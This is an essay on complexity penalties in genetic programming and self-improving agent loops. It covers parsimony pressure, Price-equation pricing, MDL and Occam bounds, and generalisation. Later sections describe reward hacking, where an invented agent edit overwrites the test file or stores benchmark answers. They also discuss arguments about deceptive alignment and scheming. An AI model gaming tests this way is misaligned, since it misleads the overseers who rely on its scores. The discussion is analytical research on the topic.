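*The Evolution of Size and Shape* (Langdon, Soule and colleagues, 1999) attributes growth to the number of long programs. This explanation does not depend on crossover, so it is the most likely of the five to apply to a language model that edits its own harness. Another, simpler reason such loops grow is that the proposer usually adds something. Each turn of the Darwin Gödel Machine calls for one new feature, and the archive accepts candidates that score no better than their parents.

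A strict baseline rule blocks growth that leaves the score unchanged. Lissovoi and Oliveto (2019), in *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming*, list rejecting such neutral changes among the common defences against bloat. But useless code can still get in if the same edit also contains a real improvement, or if a lucky run raises the score.

### Subtracting size from the score

The best-known remedy is parsimony pressure, which Koza used in his early work. It lowers each program's fitness in proportion to its size:

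$$f_{sel}(x) = f(x) - c\,\ell(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the original fitness of program $x$, and $\ell(x)$ is its size. In earlier formulas $c$ stood for a candidate, but here it is the parsimony coefficient, the penalty per node. The software uses the adjusted fitness only to decide which programs breed, and uses the original fitness to check whether a program has solved the problem.

Suppose one program scores 0.62 with 400 nodes and another scores 0.60 with 250. The larger one leads by 0.02 and has 150 more nodes, so the two tie when the penalty per node is $c = 0.02/150$, or about 0.00013. The larger program wins by 0.580 to 0.575 when $c = 0.0001$, but the smaller one wins by 0.55 to 0.54 when $c = 0.0002$.

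A good penalty rate is hard to choose in advance. The table shows an invented population of four programs under four penalty rates. The programs' average size is now 250. The last column assumes that a program's chance of breeding is proportional to its adjusted fitness, and that breeding itself doesn't change the average size.

| Price per node | Size 100 | Size 200 | Size 300 | Size 400 | Expected average size next |
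|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.560 | 0.620 | 267 |
| 0.00013 | 0.387 | 0.474 | 0.521 | 0.568 | 265 |
| 0.00072 | 0.328 | 0.356 | 0.344 | 0.332 | 250 |
| 0.0015 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.110 | 0.020 | 183 |

The penalty rate that produced a tie in the first example barely slows growth here. At roughly ten times that rate, selection favours the worst program because it is the smallest. If the designer keeps the rate that high, the population moves towards tiny programs that do nothing useful.

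The right penalty per node also changes during a run. A hundred extra nodes might raise fitness by 0.1 early on but by only 0.005 later, so a penalty that was too small to matter at the start can end up outweighing every improvement still available.

A badly chosen complexity penalty can hurt some runs more than others. Soule and Foster (1998), in *Effects of Code Growth and Parsimony Pressure on Populations in Genetic Programming*, found that the poor average results under parsimony pressure came from "failed" populations, which hid the good results of the others. For someone who can pay for only one run of an agent loop, the chance of such a failure may matter more than the average.

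### Calculating the price from the population

The price can instead be recalculated every generation. The method rests on an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection.

Take $N$ programs with sizes $\ell_i$ and fitnesses $f_i$, with averages $\mu$ and $\bar f$. If breeding is proportional to fitness, program $i$ has an expected share $p_i = f_i/(N\bar f)$ of the next generation. The average size of the parents, weighted by those shares, is

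$$\sum_i p_i \ell_i = \frac{1}{\bar f}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_i f_i\ell_i = \frac{\bar f\mu + \mathrm{Cov}(\ell,f)}{\bar f} = \mu + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,f)}{\bar f}$$

The middle step uses the definition of covariance, which is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. Children may also differ in size from their parents. If the children of program $i$ are larger than it by $\delta_i$ on average, the expected change in average size is

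$$E[\Delta\mu] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,f)}{\bar f} + \sum_i p_i\delta_i$$

The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of mutation and crossover. On average, ordinary subtree crossover removes as much material as it inserts, so the second term is zero. Average size then grows only if larger programs tend to be fitter.

Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, used this result to set the price. Replacing $f$ with $f - c\ell$ turns the covariance into $\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,f) - c\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)$. This is zero when

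$$c = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,f)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$$

In the population of four, dividing the covariance of 9 by the variance of 12,500 gives the table's value of $c$, 0.00072. This is also the slope of the straight line that best predicts fitness from size, so subtracting $c\ell$ credits each program for doing better than its size would suggest.

In experiments, the method tightly controlled average size. Poli and McPhee also made the average follow a changing target, such as a wave between 100 and 200 nodes.

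The calculation assumes that programs breed in proportion to their adjusted fitness, so adjusted fitness has to stay positive. It also assumes that crossover and mutation have no bias towards larger or smaller programs. It predicts only an expected value, so the average size in a small population will drift. It keeps the current average size but doesn't show whether that size is good. If smaller programs are fitter, $c$ becomes negative and the formula rewards larger programs.

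Agent loops break some of these assumptions. A language model that mostly adds code makes $\delta_i$ positive, so programs grow even when selection is neutral. If every child is larger than its parent by the same amount $\delta$, solving the equation again gives

$$c = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,f) + \delta\bar f}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell) + \delta\mu}$$

If children are 10 nodes larger than their parents, the penalty per node for the four invented programs rises from 0.00072 to about 0.00095. This extension follows from algebra and has not been tested. It also can't help a loop that compares one candidate with one incumbent. For two programs, covariance divided by variance is exactly the penalty per node at which they tie, so the rule can't choose between them.

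### Ties, separate objectives and limits

Lissovoi and Oliveto describe two ways to favor smaller programs without setting a penalty weight. Lexicographic parsimony pressure prefers the smaller program only when fitness is equal. Pareto parsimony pressure treats size and fitness as separate objectives and keeps every program that no other program dominates. The Pareto method needs a minimum fitness to exclude the empty program.

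How much a tie-breaker helps depends on the problem. *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* (Doerr, Lagodzinski and colleagues, 2018) proved limits for a toy problem called MAJORITY. Each candidate solution is a tree containing labels for $n$ variables and their negations. A variable counts towards fitness if its plain label is present and at least as common as its negated one. The search repeatedly makes a random change to a single tree and keeps the result unless fitness falls.

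If the starting tree has $T$ leaves, the expected number of steps is of order $T + n\log n$ when the smaller tree wins ties. Without this tie-breaker, it is at most of order $T\log T + n(\log n)^3$, so ignoring size slows the search on this problem by no more than logarithmic factors. For a related problem, ORDER, the known upper bound without a tie-breaker depends on how large the tree becomes during the run.

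Using size as a tie-breaker matters only when two agents' scores are equal. An agent graded pass or fail on ten tasks will often tie with its parent, but one graded on average running time almost never will.

A hard size limit is simpler still, but its effect depends on how the system handles children that exceed it. Many early systems replaced any oversized child with a copy of its parent. Parents close to the limit had oversized children most often, so the software copied them most often, and the population filled up with programs just under the limit. Giving oversized children a fitness of zero, or trying the crossover again, avoids this.

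One rule of thumb is to set the limit 50% to 200% above the estimated size of the smallest program that could solve the problem. That size is difficult to estimate for an open-ended agent. A fixed limit also makes the number of possible programs finite, which some guarantees require.

The Tarpeian method gives zero fitness to a random share of the larger-than-average programs before testing. These programs are never run, which would be attractive for agents whose tests cost hundreds of dollars. Dabhi and Chaudhary point out that the method becomes too aggressive when the share is large, because it discards large programs without checking how good they are.

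### Prices from statistics

Statisticians face a similar choice when they compare models of different sizes. In the three formulas below, $k$ is the number of fitted parameters, $n$ is the number of observations, and $\hat L$ is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the data. A lower result is better in each formula.

| Criterion | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum description length (MDL) | $L(H) + L(D \mid H)$ | Bits needed to write down the model $H$, plus bits needed to write down the data $D$ with its help |
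| Akaike information criterion (AIC) | $2k - 2\ln\hat L$ | An estimate of how badly the model will predict new data, relative to other models |
| Bayesian information criterion (BIC) | $k\ln n - 2\ln\hat L$ | An approximation of how improbable the model is given the data, if all models started out equally likely |

Under AIC, an extra parameter is worth adding only if it raises $\ln\hat L$ by more than 1. Under BIC, the increase has to be more than $\frac{1}{2}\ln n$, which is about 3.5 with a thousand observations.

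MDL is the easiest to apply to programs, and researchers used it in genetic programming in the 1990s. Suppose the earlier programs, with 400 and 250 nodes, ran on 1,000 test cases. If there are 16 kinds of node, each node takes 4 bits to write down, so the larger program takes 600 more bits. If each answer is a 10-bit number, correcting a wrong answer takes 10 bits. The larger program makes 20 fewer errors, so it needs 200 fewer bits for corrections. Marking which answers are wrong takes nearly the same number of bits for both. MDL therefore picks the smaller program.

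With 10,000 test cases and the same scores, the larger program would save 2,000 bits and be selected. The penalty per node falls from 0.0004 to 0.00004 because a lead of 0.02 over many cases is stronger evidence than the same lead over a few. The AIC and BIC penalties also shrink as the number of observations grows, once $\ln\hat L$ is averaged over the observations. A fixed penalty per node doesn't account for the number of tests behind a score.

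AIC, BIC and MDL don't directly give a complexity penalty for a harness. AIC and BIC assume a statistical model with parameters fitted to data, and a page of instructions has no obvious parameter count. MDL needs an agreed way to turn both the harness and its failures into bits. A line such as "run the tests before finishing" takes few bits only because the language model can already interpret it, so the result depends on whether the code book includes the language model.

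### Choosing what to count

A penalty also needs a measure of complexity, and designers count very different things.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | How much a person has to read | How hard each line is, and what it costs to run |
| Length of the edit | How hard one change is to review | Total size after many small edits |
| Prompt tokens | What each call to the model costs to read | The code that assembles the prompt |
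| Parameters | The size of a trained model | The software around it |
| Running time | Cost in use | How hard the program is to understand or change |

Two measures of complexity can easily rank the same candidates in opposite orders. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) compares a starting agent with versions that evolved from it. The starting agent pastes the code and output of every earlier attempt into its prompts, which grow throughout the run, while the evolved agents use a summary of limited length.

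In an invented example, adding a summariser increases the harness from 300 to 420 lines but cuts the average prompt from 60,000 to 9,000 tokens. A penalty on lines of code would favour the original, even though the new version is simpler when measured by prompt tokens. Long prompts can end runs, as happened in five of the starting agent's runs on one benchmark when the prompt no longer fitted into the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

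Even measures of code structure can disagree. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, which for ordinary code is the number of decision points plus one, so a function with 11 decision points scores 12. Splitting it into three functions with 4, 4 and 3 decision points gives scores of 5, 5 and 4. The highest score falls from 12 to 5, but the total rises from 12 to 14.

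This happens in practice. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, gave coding agents a report after each change, listing every function they had just edited with a complexity above 6. The reports were feedback and played no part in selecting candidates. To measure the result, Chapados and colleagues used the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions scoring above 10:

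$$E_{10} = \frac{\sum_f c_f\sqrt{n_f}\,\mathbf{1}\{c_f > 10\}}{\sum_f c_f\sqrt{n_f}}$$

Here $c_f$ is the complexity of function $f$ and $n_f$ is its number of lines, excluding blank lines and comments. On SlopCodeBench, where agents extend their own programs to meet a series of new requirements, the reports cut this share almost to zero for all four models tested. For GPT-6 Luna, it fell from 0.696 to 0.004. Giving agents reports on both complexity and test coverage had no clear effect on hidden test results for any single model, although one pooled analysis does not rule out a small loss on SlopCodeBench.

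Much of the drop came from splitting functions. When Chapados and colleagues merged single-use helper functions back into the code that called them, for agents with and without reports, only 8% to 18% of the difference on SlopCodeBench remained for three of the models. Total branching there still fell by 14% to 21%, so the agents did simplify some of the code. On Commit0, where agents rebuild Python libraries from specifications, total branching changed by less than 4% for two of the three models.

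### Autoresearch leaves the weighing to the agent

Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, has no numerical complexity penalty. Its agent works on a training script of about 630 lines. Each experiment runs five minutes of training and produces a validation score in bits per byte, where lower is better. *AutoResearch Explorer*, a website that presents the code, gives the pace as about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

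The agent's instructions also include a rule about simplicity. As the software company Verdent summarises it, a tiny improvement that adds ugly complexity isn't worth keeping, while deleting code without losing performance always is. The part about deleting code works like a tie-breaker, but the penalty for added complexity has no set size, so the agent has to decide what counts as tiny or ugly. The choice is therefore less mechanical than *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests, since its description considers only the metric.

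Unlike a line count, an agent can tell twenty clear lines from five obscure ones, and splitting a function won't automatically fool it. But another agent might judge the same change differently, and the model that judges the change is the one that wrote it.

Published results give little evidence of how well the rule works. In one run described on the website Garry's List, the agent kept 15 of 83 experiments. Most of the listed changes adjust existing settings, such as halving the batch size or doubling a learning rate. These add almost no code, so the simplicity rule had little effect on which changes were kept. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) uses a similar loop to study whether compression is associated with generalisation, and its prompt states that there is only one metric.

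Other experiments suggest that verbal instructions have an uneven effect. Chapados and colleagues gave some agents their general feedback instructions without any measurements. On SlopCodeBench, these instructions alone lowered the share of complexity in large functions by 0.13 to 0.38, depending on the model. On Commit0, they helped only two of the four models. Naming the functions and their scores lowered the share further for every model on both benchmarks.

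In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026), a language model evolved training algorithms and was instructed to favour shorter answers without losing accuracy. Only 6 of 10 variants shortened the answers. The best variant cut the average answer from 473.6 to 335.7 words and raised the overall score from 47.8 to 51.7. It pushed for shorter answers only when they were correct, and mostly on problems the model usually solved.

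### Numerical penalties in agent systems

Making the penalty depend on success solves the problem of tiny, useless programs. *FrogNano* (2026) does this when training the weights of a small coding model. A successful run of $n$ generated tokens earns

$$R = 1 - \alpha\max\left(0, \ln\frac{n}{N}\right)$$

The penalty applies only after the first $N$ tokens, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The penalty is logarithmic, so each doubling of length beyond $N$ adds the same amount. Failed runs get no length penalty, so the model can't gain anything by failing quickly.

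*Lark* (2025), which evolves written strategies, multiplies instead of subtracting:

$$R(x) = B(x)\left(1 - \lambda\max\left(0, \frac{T(x) - T_{target}}{T_{target}}\right)\right)$$

$B(x)$ is the strategy's score before the penalty, and $T(x)$ is its length in tokens. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a strategy of twice the target length loses half its score. An empty strategy that scores zero stays at zero, and strategies gain nothing by being shorter than the target. Unlike a fixed deduction per token, this penalty takes more points from a good strategy than from a poor one of the same length.

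Efficiency can also be the goal, with capability as the constraint. *SoL-Pi* (2026) searches for harness changes that save tokens and accepts a change only if the agent can still do the required work. The agent that proposes changes does not control the metrics or the tolerances.

The most detailed numerical rule for harnesses is in *RRSI*. Xia and colleagues measure complexity as the tokens an agent uses on its tasks, not the length of the harness. If a candidate's gain in score $\Delta S$ is larger than the noise they measured beforehand, its relative growth in tokens $\Delta C$ must satisfy

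$$\Delta C \le \beta_0 + \beta_1\Delta S$$

For coding, $\beta_0$ is 0.10 and $\beta_1$ is 44.5. The benchmark has 89 tasks and the agent tries each twice, so one extra success raises the score by 1/178 and allows another 25% in tokens. In an example from Xia and colleagues, a candidate with seven extra successes may use up to 185% more tokens, so its actual increase of 130% is within the limit. Among the candidates that pass this and the other checks, the highest score wins, regardless of token use.

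This works like parsimony pressure with a free allowance, and the price is low. Three extra successes count as noise, so the formula applies from four upwards, where it already allows growth of 110%. The allowance is relative to the current incumbent, so two such steps could more than quadruple token use. (Both figures follow from the published settings and are not results of the paper.)

In the coding runs, a score gain within the noise earns the candidate no credit. The candidate has to save tokens or include a type of component, such as a memory or a subagent, that no earlier winning edit had touched. Apart from the bonus for new components, this rule treats any score difference within the noise as a tie and breaks it in favor of the candidate that uses fewer tokens.

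*RRSI* also limits the size of each edit. A candidate may combine three or four changes in the first round, but only one by the end. If changes to some part of the harness have brought no gain for four or five rounds, the proposer is told to remove the unproductive additions.

Xia and colleagues compared versions of the method on legal tasks, where the starting harness used 1.56 million tokens per attempt:

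| Rules in force | Score on tasks used for selection | Tokens per attempt (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 1.56 |
| None | 92.8 | 3.80 |
| Only those on proposals | 91.5 | 3.59 |
| Only those on acceptance | 90.7 | 2.69 |
| All | 90.5 | 2.42 |

The acceptance rules account for most of the saving. They include both the noise check and the limit on token growth, and no run removed only the token limit, so its separate effect is unknown. Even with every rule applied, the final harness used 55% more tokens than the original. The full set of rules also lowered the score on the tasks used for selection by 2.3 points, though some of the lost points may have come from overfitting.

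## Does penalising complexity prevent overfitting and cheating?

Saving tokens and keeping code readable are good enough reasons to penalise complexity. Many designers also hope that smaller programs will do better on new tasks, since a large program has more room to fit the quirks of the tasks used for selection. Statistical theory supports this up to a point, but it deals with luck and overfitting rather than cheating, which may take very little code.

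### The Occam bound

There are few short programs, so it is unlikely that any of them does well on many test cases by chance. The Occam bound turns this into a guarantee. Suppose a program that takes $L$ bits to write down succeeds on a share $\hat p$ of $n$ test cases, and would succeed on a share $p$ of all possible cases. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\hat p - p \le \sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

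*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives a more general form, in which any weighting of the programs can replace their length, provided the weighting is fixed in advance.

For one program picked beforehand, the chance that its test score exceeds its true success rate by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The proof allows each program of $L$ bits an error probability of $\delta 2^{-L}$. If no program's code is the beginning of another's, these probabilities add up to at most $\delta$. Setting $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to $\delta 2^{-L}$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the bound.

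The bound covers all programs at once, so it holds even after a loop has tried thousands of candidates and learned from every result. It requires that the test cases be independent draws from the same distribution as future cases, and that the encoding used to write programs not be adapted to those test cases.

For an edit of 200 bytes, or 1,600 bits, to an incumbent that predates the test cases, the bound requires about 55,600 cases to keep the gap below 0.1 with 95% confidence. If a loop adopts ten such edits using the same cases, their total length is 16,000 bits and the requirement rises to about 555,000. (These figures, and the others in this part without a named source, are the author's own arithmetic.) For programs that make no errors on the test cases, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a sharper version that bounds the true error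 rate by $(L\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta))/n$. By that formula, the single edit needs about 11,100 cases.

Agent loops use far fewer tasks than that. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each candidate on at most 200, and with that number the bound allows a gap of 1.67 between two scores that can't differ by more than 1. A guarantee that the gap is at most 0.1 would cover only about 1.4 bits, slightly more than it takes to choose between two versions named in advance. With 500 tasks, it would cover 10 bits, enough to choose from a list of about a thousand versions.

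The bound is a worst case, so it doesn't show that a 200-byte edit will overfit, and it is too loose to be useful at this scale. Testing on fresh tasks gives the same guarantee with far fewer tasks. For one finished candidate of any length, 150 tasks that the loop has never used are enough to keep the gap below 0.1.

A code based on a language model can shorten a description, because the model assigns a probability to every text and likely texts need few bits. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, measured prompt length this way to select prompts that ask a model whether online comments are hate speech. Selecting for accuracy alone produced a long definition with a training error of 8.7% and a test error of 14.1%. Selecting for the lowest bound on test error produced "Is this hate speech?", with a training error of 13.1% and a test error of 11.2%.

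Here the preference for a short description seems to have reduced overfitting. But with 160 examples, the bound guaranteed only that the error on a yes-or-no question was below 46.8%. When the code had no information about the topic, the prompt selected by the bound had a test error of 14.9%, slightly worse than the 14.5% of a hand-written prompt. The evidence comes from a single dataset.

### Do smaller programs generalise better?

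In 2006, Gagné, Schoenauer and colleagues tested the idea directly in *Genetic Programming, Validation Sets, and Parsimony Pressure*, evolving programs for six standard classification problems. They ran each setup 100 times per problem, with 1,000 programs and 100 generations per run. One setup ignored program size when selecting programs to breed, and another chose the smaller program whenever two made the same number of training errors.

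| Data | Training error, size ignored | Test error, size ignored | Training error, smaller wins ties | Test error, smaller wins ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.7% | 3.4% | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Contraceptive choice | 26.3% | 31.2% | 27.0% | 31.7% |
| German credit | 22.7% | 29.3% | 22.6% | 29.1% |
| Radar signals | 4.1% | 10.5% | 4.2% | 10.1% |
| Diabetes | 19.9% | 25.2% | 20.1% | 24.7% |
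| Spam | 12.8% | 13.6% | 13.3% | 14.2% |

The programs shrank from 83 nodes to 22 on the cancer data and from 175 to 142 on the credit data, but they still overfitted. On the radar data, the smaller programs made more than twice as many errors on new cases as on the training cases.

Another setup bred programs on two thirds of the training data and used the remaining third as a validation set to pick a winner from the Pareto front of error and size. With the tie-breaker added, the winning programs averaged 6.5 nodes on the cancer data and 55 on the credit data, and test error stayed within one percentage point of the original on all six problems. The gap between training and test error narrowed, mainly because training error rose. On the radar data, training error rose from 4.1% to 7.7%, while test error rose from 10.5% to 11.0%.

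The smaller programs needed less computation, were easier to read, and were about as accurate. A tie-breaker is a mild penalty on complexity, and a stronger one might have a larger effect, good or bad. Gagné and colleagues cite earlier work for and against such penalties, including a study in which favouring simple programs sometimes increased errors on new data.

The link is weak partly because a program's size is a poor guide to how it behaves. Dabhi and Chaudhary report a finding that bloat and overfitting are independent, so curing one need not cure the other. They distinguish a program's size from the complexity of its output, which researchers have measured by the degree of the polynomial needed to approximate it. The expression $\sin(1000x)$ is tiny but oscillates fast enough that it can fit a lot of noise, while a large program full of inactive code may compute a straight line.

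Newer results from agents seem to support restraint more strongly than older results do, though they don't clearly support small size. Xia and colleagues tested the harnesses from the comparison above, which had evolved on legal tasks, on 40 held-out legal tasks and three unfamiliar office-work benchmarks.

| Rules in force | Held-out legal tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 86.9 | 39.7 |
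| None | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| Only those on proposals | 88.7 | 41.0 |
| Only those on acceptance | 88.8 | 41.9 |
| All | 89.2 | 43.6 |

The rules made almost no difference on the legal tasks, even though the harness evolved without them used 57% more tokens than the one evolved with all of them. On the unfamiliar benchmarks, evolution gained 3.9 points with the rules and 0.6 without. But the rules do more than limit token growth, and no run tested that limit alone, so lower complexity may have contributed little to the larger gain.

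Drawing new tasks each round may discourage needless complexity without an explicit penalty. *Fitness and Overfitness* (Rappeport and Nitzan, 2025) simulates organisms as functions that map a cue from the environment to a response, and measures a function's complexity by its number of parameters. Every generation brings a new random cue, and functions with better responses become more common. The best response in any one generation usually came from the most complex class, but that function tended to do badly in the next. Over time, functions about as complex as the environment won out, even though size was not penalised. The simulation has no mutation, so it shows how selection acts on existing variety, but not how a loop that keeps producing new edits would behave.

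### When the penalty blocks the search

Preferring smaller programs can also prevent improvement. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (Kötzing, Lagodzinski and colleagues, 2018) studies variants of the MAJORITY problem described above, which compares the number of plain and negated labels for each variable in a tree. In one variant, the plain labels must outnumber the negated ones by a fixed margin, say two. If a variable has no labels in the tree yet, adding one plain label doesn't improve the score and makes the tree larger, so a search that breaks ties by size rejects it. The search gets stuck permanently because it never keeps the first label long enough to add a second.

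The other two variants require two thirds of a variable's labels to be plain, and one of them adds a bonus for larger majorities. "Works" in the table means the search finishes in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size.

| What counts | Small changes, smaller wins ties | Small changes, size ignored | Joining trees, smaller wins ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain labels lead by a fixed number | Fails | Works in experiments | Works |
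| Two thirds are plain | Works | Works in experiments, but slower | Works |
| Two thirds are plain, with a bonus | Works | Fails | Works |

Neither size policy works for all three variants when the search makes one small change at a time. The method in the last column joins two whole trees and then trims the result, so it can add several useful labels at once.

An agent loop can run into the same obstacle. A logging tool may be useless until a second edit makes the agent read the logs, and a rule that favours smaller harnesses would reject the tool before that edit is made. The proposer can avoid this by putting both edits into one candidate, but that makes it harder to see which one helped.

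### Why very large networks can generalise

Large neural networks often have more parameters than training examples and can even fit random labels, yet larger ones usually do better on new data. This seems to contradict the case for simplicity, but Wilson argues that the Occam bound handles it well, because the bound depends on how far the trained network can be compressed and not on how many parameters it has. After training, larger networks can often be stored in less memory than smaller ones. Wilson cites a bound of this kind for a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes. It guarantees an error rate below 16.6% with at least 95% probability.

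Part of the explanation is that a large network can fit its training data in many ways. Some settings of the weights work only if every weight is exact, while others still work after small changes and so take fewer digits to write down. As networks grow, these less exact settings make up a larger share of the possible solutions, so training is more likely to find one. This would also explain double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as networks grow. Wilson still considers it an open question why larger networks have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions.

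Wilson also prefers a soft penalty to a hard limit. In one experiment, a degree-15 polynomial with heavier penalties on its higher powers matched or beat both a degree-2 polynomial and an unpenalised degree-15 one, whatever the amount of data. It used its extra capacity only when the data required a more complex fit.

Lines of code are as crude a measure of a harness's complexity as parameter count is of a network's. A single line containing the answer to a test task adds overfitting to the test tasks, but a long tool written before anyone looked at those tasks adds none.

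### Long answer tables and short exploits

Even a tight bound guarantees only that the agent would get a similar score on new cases of the same kind of test. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) distinguishes error caused by too little data, which such bounds control, from error caused by misalignment, which more data does not remove. A complexity penalty discourages overfitting but can encourage cheating.

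Suppose an invented agent solves half of 200 tasks, and each thousand tokens added to its harness costs 0.02 points. The loop compares three edits:

| Edit | Tasks solved | Tokens added | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Better debugging instructions | 0.60 | 1,500 | 0.030 | 0.570 |
| Stored answers to the 100 failed tasks | 1.00 | 30,000 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
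| An instruction to overwrite the test file | 1.00 | 40 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Without a penalty, the stored answers and the exploit tie for first place. The penalty removes the stored answers but leaves the exploit far ahead. Raising the penalty can't help, because the exploit is shorter than the honest edit and scores better. Even if the honest edit solved as many tasks as the exploit, the penalty would put the exploit ahead.

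The penalty doesn't reliably stop memorising either. Storing one answer raises the share of solved tasks by 1/200, or 0.005. If the answer takes 300 tokens, the penalty is 0.006, so storing it lowers the score. But if each answer is a number that takes 20 tokens to store, the penalty is only 0.0004, and storing it raises the score. To prevent that, the designer would have to set the penalty above 0.25 per thousand tokens, and the honest edit would then be penalised by more than 0.375 for a gain of 0.10. Using more test tasks helps, because each stored answer then adds less to the score.

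Xia and colleagues guard against memorising with a check separate from the complexity limit. Before a candidate runs, a language model reads its changes and rejects any that contain task names, answers or other logic specific to the benchmark. This can catch a 20-token answer that a complexity penalty would let through. It may miss a general trick for fooling graders, because such a trick need not mention any task.

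### Moving complexity out of the count

A loop can also lower the penalty without making anything simpler. At the earlier penalty of 0.02 per thousand lines, replacing a 2,000-line parser with a five-line request to a language model raises the score by about 0.04, but may make the agent slower, more expensive and less predictable. Moving the parser into an outside library or packing it into fewer, denser lines also raises the score. Some of these changes are good engineering, but line count is only a proxy for simplicity, so selection can also favour changes that shorten the code without improving it.

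Counting the tokens a system uses when it runs, as Xia and colleagues do, would catch the extra requests to the model but miss an hour of brute-force search in ordinary code, which uses no tokens.

Complexity can also move into the code book used to measure description length. In the hate-speech experiment by Madras and colleagues, the hand-written prompt had a log-likelihood of −39.6 when the language model was given no information about the topic and −26.9 when it was given a short introduction. If these are natural logarithms, the same prompt takes 57 bits without the introduction and 39 with it. This saving is legitimate if the introduction was written without using the test cases, but the guarantee no longer holds if the loop can rewrite the introduction once results are available.

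One remedy is to count the code book's length too. *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* (2026) describes an agent's successful action sequences with a dictionary of reusable skills. Its bound on the length of future sequences includes a term that grows with the dictionary's length, so moving a routine into the dictionary increases that term. A harness score could likewise count the length of any library or memory file that the loop can edit, though it would still leave out the underlying language model.

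### Short descriptions and internal goals

When a loop trains weights, pressure for simplicity may also affect what the resulting model pursues. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) argue that pressure for short descriptions makes training more likely to produce models that are themselves optimisers, meaning that they search for actions that do well by some internal objective. For example, a general method for solving mazes can be shorter than the list of turns through one long maze, so training that strongly favours short programs could produce a general maze solver from a single maze.

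An agent's internal objective may differ from the intended one. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks red things does equally well until it meets a blue door. Many unintended objectives fit the training data like this, so Hubinger and colleagues expect some of them will usually be shorter to describe than the intended one. Something similar can happen in the text of a harness, where "Make the tests pass" is shorter than the same instruction with a ban on editing the tests.

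Penalising running time works differently, and Hubinger and colleagues call it a "double-edged sword". It favours rules of thumb worked out during training, because an internal search takes time whenever the model runs. But if an internal optimiser appears anyway, the penalty favours one that pursues an easy proxy, because working out what the intended objective requires also takes time.

A time penalty should also count against a model that behaves well only to get through training, since it has to keep checking whether training is over. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger argues that the penalty isn't guaranteed to rule out such models. If the fastest way to handle a wide range of tasks is to train a new model for each one, then the fastest program contains a training procedure, and that procedure might not favour fast models. One commenter objected that the fastest program could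 have good policies built in from the start. Hubinger replied that looking them up would take too long once there were enough different tasks. *Distillation of "How likely is deceptive alignment?"*, which summarises Hubinger's later arguments, adds that models trained to use less computation would not perform competitively.

Others doubt the argument from simplicity. Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), thinks models that scheme for power can probably have simpler goals than other models, but is suspicious of the assumptions about what simplicity means and whether training selects for it. Belrose and Pope go further in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attacking the inference from "more bad goals than good ones fit the training data" to "training will probably produce a bad one". By the same reasoning, a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems should fail on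 nearly all of the other 100 million, since almost every function that fits the 992 gets nearly all the others wrong. In practice such networks generalise. Belrose and Pope also argue that if "simple" means "has a short description in an efficient code", it is just another word for "likely", so nobody can use it to show what is likely.

Their comparison is strong evidence about new problems of the same kind, but weaker evidence against the red-door example, which depends on a difference that never appears in the training data.

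Yang and colleagues have since studied a case of that sort, comparing language models that see all their earlier working with models that solve each part of a problem in a separate context. In training, the answer to an inner step could happen to equal the final answer, and a model that saw everything could learn to copy it. They proved that a learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with its training data can choose such a shortcut over the true rule and still do perfectly on new problems from the same distribution. In their experiments, the models that saw everything failed on problems only modestly longer than those in training, while the others stayed accurate. The experiments don't show that the models had internal goals, so they support only the claim that a preference for short rules can select the wrong one. Hiding the misleading text fixed the problem, but a stronger preference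 for short rules would not have hidden it.

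## How often does a candidate beat the baseline by luck?

The guarantees behind complexity penalties require far more test cases than agent loops use, so in practice the baseline rule has to screen out candidates that score well by luck. The most common version, greedy acceptance, accepts any candidate that scores higher than the baseline, however small the margin. Over a hundred rounds, this amounts to running a hundred statistical tests without correcting for multiple comparisons.

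### A hundred equal candidates

Suppose the incumbent and every candidate would solve half of all possible tasks, so no edit makes any difference. Each version attempts 40 tasks, with independent results. If the loop runs both versions afresh every round, the candidate wins about 46% of the comparisons, the incumbent wins another 46%, and the rest are ties. After 100 rounds, the loop has adopted about 46 useless edits. It can also adopt harmful ones, since a candidate that would solve only 45% of tasks still beats the incumbent about 29% of the time. (The figures in this part without a named source are the author's own arithmetic.)

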